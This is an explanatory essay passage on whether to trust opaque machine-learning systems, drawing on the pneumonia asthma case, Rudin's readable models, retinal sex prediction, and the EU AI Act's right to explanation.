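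Sutton is just as dismissive of language models, which he predicts people will one day see as a "momentary fixation of the world", according to NUS News. The Decoder notes that many researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, and some at DeepMind, still expect a lot from them. The two approaches can be combined. AlphaProof began with human proofs before it generated its own, and developers now routinely train language models first on human text and then by trial and error on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Starting from human knowledge reduces the number of trials a program needs, but it does not provide a way to score a treatment that no doctor has tried.

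## Relying on judgement that nobody can explain

If a system for treating sepsis passed a large trial but nobody could explain why it chose its doses, a hospital would have to decide whether the trial was enough evidence to use it. Doctors have used drugs before without fully understanding how they work. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but nobody knew how it relieved pain until John Vane worked out the main mechanism in 1971. Anaesthetists still cannot fully explain how their drugs make people unconscious.

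People also trust experts who cannot explain their judgement. Nurses noticed infections in newborns before they could say how, and a hospital that acted only on stated reasons would have had to ignore them. KMWorld's *Deep learning and ignorance* quotes the publisher Tim O'Reilly, who conceded that people don't know how a network builds its model, but added that "neither do I know how I catch a ball". The columnist agrees that know-how can work without an explanation, but worries that nobody may be able to investigate further when it matters. If someone doubts that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet* in 1599, a scholar can trace the sources, but a network may combine thousands of variables in a way that no person can follow.

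Philosophers of science have a similar dispute. Inkeri Koskinen argued in 2023 that existing accounts of how scientists rely on one another require trust between scientists, and that no satisfactory account covers science based on AI. Peters replies in *Living with Uncertainty* (2024) that such trust does not require full transparency. He seems to be right, since doctors have never fully understood how aspirin works, though they did have evidence of its effects.

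A drug trial is strong evidence partly because researchers decide at random who gets the drug, so if more patients recover in that group, the drug is the likely reason. Most learned models have passed a weaker test, in which researchers compare the model's predictions with what happened to patients in old records. A model can do very well on this test and still be dangerous to act on.

### The asthma patients

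*Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes a project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen one who survived. Guessing gives 0.5. On one set of records, neural networks reached 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about a patient.

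Another program in the project was less accurate than the networks, but it learned readable if–then rules. One was that pneumonia patients with asthma had a *lower* risk of dying. This was true in the records because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which reduced their risk to below that of other patients. If a hospital had relied on the rule to send them home, they would have missed that care and their risk would have been much higher.

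The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern. They could have checked by giving a network the same patient twice, once with asthma and once without, but they would not have suspected asthma without the readable rule. They also knew several ways to correct the networks for asthma, but decided against using the networks on patients because nobody could tell what other patterns of this kind they contained. For example, pregnant women may also have received extra care. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but as a single weight that anyone could change, so the project used it despite its lower accuracy.

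More testing on similar records would not have exposed the problem, because the pattern would have held there too. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, says that such a model is good for a health insurer but needs repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment. The insurer wants to know how patients do under the usual care, while the doctor is choosing the care. A randomised trial would have measured the effect of acting on the predictions, but asthma patients could have died in it. If the trial included few of them, average outcomes might even have been better with the network.

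Caruana and colleagues later returned to the project's other set of records, which covered 14,199 patients, with a more accurate type of readable model:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β<sub>0</sub> + Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *f*<sub>*j*</sub>(*x*<sub>*j*</sub>) + Σ<sub>*i*,*j*</sub> *f*<sub>*ij*</sub>(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>, *x*<sub>*j*</sub>).

Here *p* is the probability of death and each *x* is a fact about the patient, such as age or temperature. Each *f*<sub>*j*</sub> is a curve that a doctor can look at, and each *f*<sub>*ij*</sub> is a coloured map for a pair of facts. The model adds up the scores from all the curves and maps. A total of −2.2 means a 10% risk of death. A fever above 41.5 °C adds at least one point, which would raise that risk to 23% or more.

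The model had 46 curves and 10 maps. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and roughly 0.86 for the old networks on the same records. The readable model therefore performed almost as well as the networks here, although Caruana and colleagues did not report this test on the records where the networks' lead had been much larger. The model is not an explicit rule, because no doctor could memorise 56 graphs and apply them, but a doctor can find a dangerous graph by inspecting them one at a time.

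The graphs showed the asthma pattern again, along with lower risks for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for a similar reason. The rules from the 1990s, which were the first readable model, had not revealed the last two patterns. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the researchers now believe that the old network had also learned the chest pain pattern.

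Someone also has to recognise that a pattern is bad. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so the rule that asthma lowers the risk looked wrong to them. But AlphaGo's move 37 also looked wrong to professional commentators, and it turned out to be a good move. If people had been able to read and edit AlphaGo's judgement, they might have removed whatever produced it. Being able to read a system's judgement helps most where people already know enough to tell a mistake from a discovery.

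### How far readable models go

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that people usually don't have to choose between an accurate model and a readable one. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that developers should stop adding explanations to unreadable models and build readable ones from the start. An explanation that matched a model in every case could replace it, and one that matches it in 90% of cases is wrong about the model in the other 10%.

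Her claim is mainly about tables of data whose columns already mean something, such as age or the number of past arrests. She says simple and complicated models often do about equally well on such data once it is properly prepared. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, the results of different methods varied by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Her team gained more by reading the results to find and fix errors in the data.

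One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions and that takes more than 130 factors into account. On data from Broward County, Florida, a program found three easily learned rules that were about as accurate. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences.

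However, COMPAS is secret rather than complicated. Experts designed it, and Rudin says people could probably read it if the company published it, so this is not a comparison with a learned network. It may also be impossible to predict arrests very well from such records, in which case a longer model could be little more accurate than three rules. In chess and Go, every position has a correct verdict, so a longer evaluation has much more room to improve on a short one.

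Rudin also describes a way to decide how long a rule should be. The program that found the three rules looks for the model *f* that minimises

error(*f*) + λ × size(*f*),

where the error is the share of training examples that the model gets wrong and the size is its number of rules. If λ is 0.01, a further rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be worth including. Someone could in principle measure how much accuracy each extra rule buys in Go in the same way, but they would first have to decide what the rules can refer to.

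When data comes in a table, people have already done much of the work of picking out meaningful features. For example, a doctor had to diagnose asthma before any model could use the diagnosis. A photograph is a grid of pixels, and no single pixel means much. Rudin thinks that developers can make image models partly readable without losing accuracy, and suggests that models for complex fields could reason from similar past cases. Seeing those cases might help a person check a decision, but examples have not given Go players a reliable rule for good shape.

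Long sequences of decisions are harder still for readable models. A model that predicts an arrest or a grid failure makes one prediction at a time, while a small error in a game can lead to positions that the model handles badly. Stockfish provides the closest test, and its first network did better than its hand-written evaluation. Its developers did not use Rudin's methods, so a better readable evaluation may exist. Rudin accepts that some fields may need an unreadable model, but says she has not found a high-stakes one. Her evidence gives little reason to expect a readable equivalent of KataGo.

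### A patient's sex in a photograph of the eye

Reading a retinal photograph falls between reading a table of data and playing Go, because it involves an image but only a single judgement. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues trained networks on photographs of the retina from 284,335 patients. The networks distinguished men's eyes from women's with an AUC of 0.97 in two separate groups of 12,026 and 999 patients. Eye doctors could not do this, and did not know that there was a visible difference.

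Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, noted that nobody had yet replicated the result. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* then reported an AUC of 0.93 for a network that clinicians had trained without writing any code. The network identified sex correctly in 86.5% of photographs in its original data, but in only 78.6% of 252 photographs from another clinic. The effect is therefore real, though accuracy depends on where the photographs come from.

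Tested results are better evidence here than in the pneumonia project, because treatment cannot have changed the answer and anyone can check it. Poplin and colleagues also predicted heart attacks and similar events over the next five years, with an AUC of 0.70. Acting on that prediction would need more caution, because the care patients received in those years could have affected the outcome.

To find out what the network was using, Poplin and colleagues made heat maps of the parts of each photograph that mattered most. For sex, the maps mostly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. But a heat map shows only where the important parts are, and these maps came from smaller, less accurate networks than the ones that scored 0.97. *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters* compares this difficulty to that of professional chess players,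 who must work out for themselves why a program's move is good.

In 2023, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues tried to put such hints into words in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*. They trained their own neural network on a few thousand photographs, then studied heat maps and photographs that the network had altered to look more male or more female. The male versions often gained extra structures that looked like blood vessels. From these observations the researchers wrote 14 hypotheses. Nine held up on 100 new photographs, and five of those also held up on another 400. In men, the network of blood vessels was longer, with more branches and more nodes. Vessels also covered a larger share of one quarter of the retina, and the area around the optic disc was darker. The differences were small. Men averaged 351 branches and women 335, with a standard deviation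 of about 60 in each group.

The researchers then taught these features to 26 ophthalmologists in a lesson of about 15 minutes that included 50 practice pairs with feedback. Before the lesson, the ophthalmologists picked the man's eye from a pair of photographs 51.6% of the time, no better than guessing. Afterwards they got 65.9% right. Thirty-one people with no experience of such photographs improved about as much, from 52.0% to 66.2%. Delavari and colleagues compare this to the quick progress of beginners at chick sexing.

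An AUC is the share of such pairs that a network would get right, so people's scores can be roughly compared with Poplin and colleagues' 0.97, although the photographs were different. After the lesson, people had moved about a third of the way from guessing to that level. Delavari and colleagues' own network scored only 0.66 and 0.73 in two tests, and they suggest that people may have learned everything the researchers had learned from it. That goes too far, because similar scores can come from different knowledge, and practice with feedback may explain part of the gain.

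The case suggests that people could state part of what the best networks use, but have not done so yet. The rest may consist of features that nobody has looked for, or of so many weak cues that nobody could learn them all. Studying a more accurate network in the same way might help to show which. The method may also be useful in medicine. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) applied a similar approach to diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*.

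### Rules that people already have

The AI researcher Subbarao Kambhampati warned in Communications of the ACM about the opposite mistake of making a machine learn from data what people could have told it. He accepts that programmers needed learning for tasks such as recognising faces, because nobody could state the rules. But he says, on anecdotal evidence, that companies now convert their written procedures into training data so that a network can learn the procedures from it. He compares this to a new employee who refuses to be told the procedures and insists on working them out by watching.

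Game programs support his argument but also show its limits. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games and became stronger than AlphaGo, which had learned from them, so discarding people's advice about strategy can help. But nobody should discard what is certainly true. AlphaGo Zero still had the exact rules of Go, and KataGo lost games over rings of stones because it misjudged something a beginner can count. Doctors knew that asthma was dangerous long before any program examined the records. A hospital could build that knowledge into its system by sending every pneumonia patient with asthma to a doctor, whatever the program predicts.

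### The right to an explanation in Europe

Someone denied a job or a loan may want reasons so they can contest the decision, however accurate the system is. Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, the organisation using the system must provide "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. It applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

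The article does not require a readable model. A bank could presumably comply by explaining that a score decided the application and which facts counted most. Rudin complained that earlier EU data protection law left it unclear whether an explanation had to be faithful to the model, and the article's words "clear and meaningful" do not settle that. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, insists that explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively. AlgoSoc argues that the right matters only where data protection law does not already give a person an explanation.

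It is less clear when the right starts to apply. The original date was 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. On 27 July, an amending law that delayed key obligations came into force, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports. The first three sections of Chapter III now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so its date may not have changed. But the postponed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so people may have little use for the right until December 2027.

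### Choosing a safeguard

Testing by outcome is enough if the test measures what happens when people act on the advice, and if the failures are tolerable. Stockfish's developers can accept a change after thousands of games without knowing why it works, because losing a test game does no harm. A hospital would need a trial that reports the average result for all patients and separate results for groups such as asthma patients.

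Restricting where a system is used helps when people know where it is likely to fail. A hospital could use a network only for patients like those in its trial, and a Go player could trust KataGo except where large rings are involved. But this does not protect against weaknesses that nobody has found, which is why the pneumonia researchers rejected their networks altogether.

When the data is a table of meaningful facts, a readable model is usually the better choice, especially if a mistake could kill or imprison someone. Rudin proposes banning unreadable models from certain high-stakes decisions when a readable one performs as well. Her weaker proposal is to make organisations report how well readable models do on the same task. This seems the better place to start, because it would also show how much accuracy organisations would lose by choosing a readable model. A hospital that chooses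 a much less accurate model because it is readable will misjudge more patients, and this harm is easy to overlook because nobody can identify those patients.

People can also use the machine to find candidates and verify them independently, as Delavari and colleagues did when they reduced 14 hypotheses to five. Nobody has to trust the network, because the evidence comes from new photographs. Similarly, nobody has to trust the source of a proof that Lean has checked. This approach works when checking an answer is much easier than finding it.

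Strategic judgement seldom allows such a check. Lee Sedol could not verify move 37 by studying the board. When people make the same kind of decision thousands of times, they can at least compare the results of following the machine with those of ignoring it. But when they can try a plan only once, the machine has no relevant track record, and often the experts don't either.
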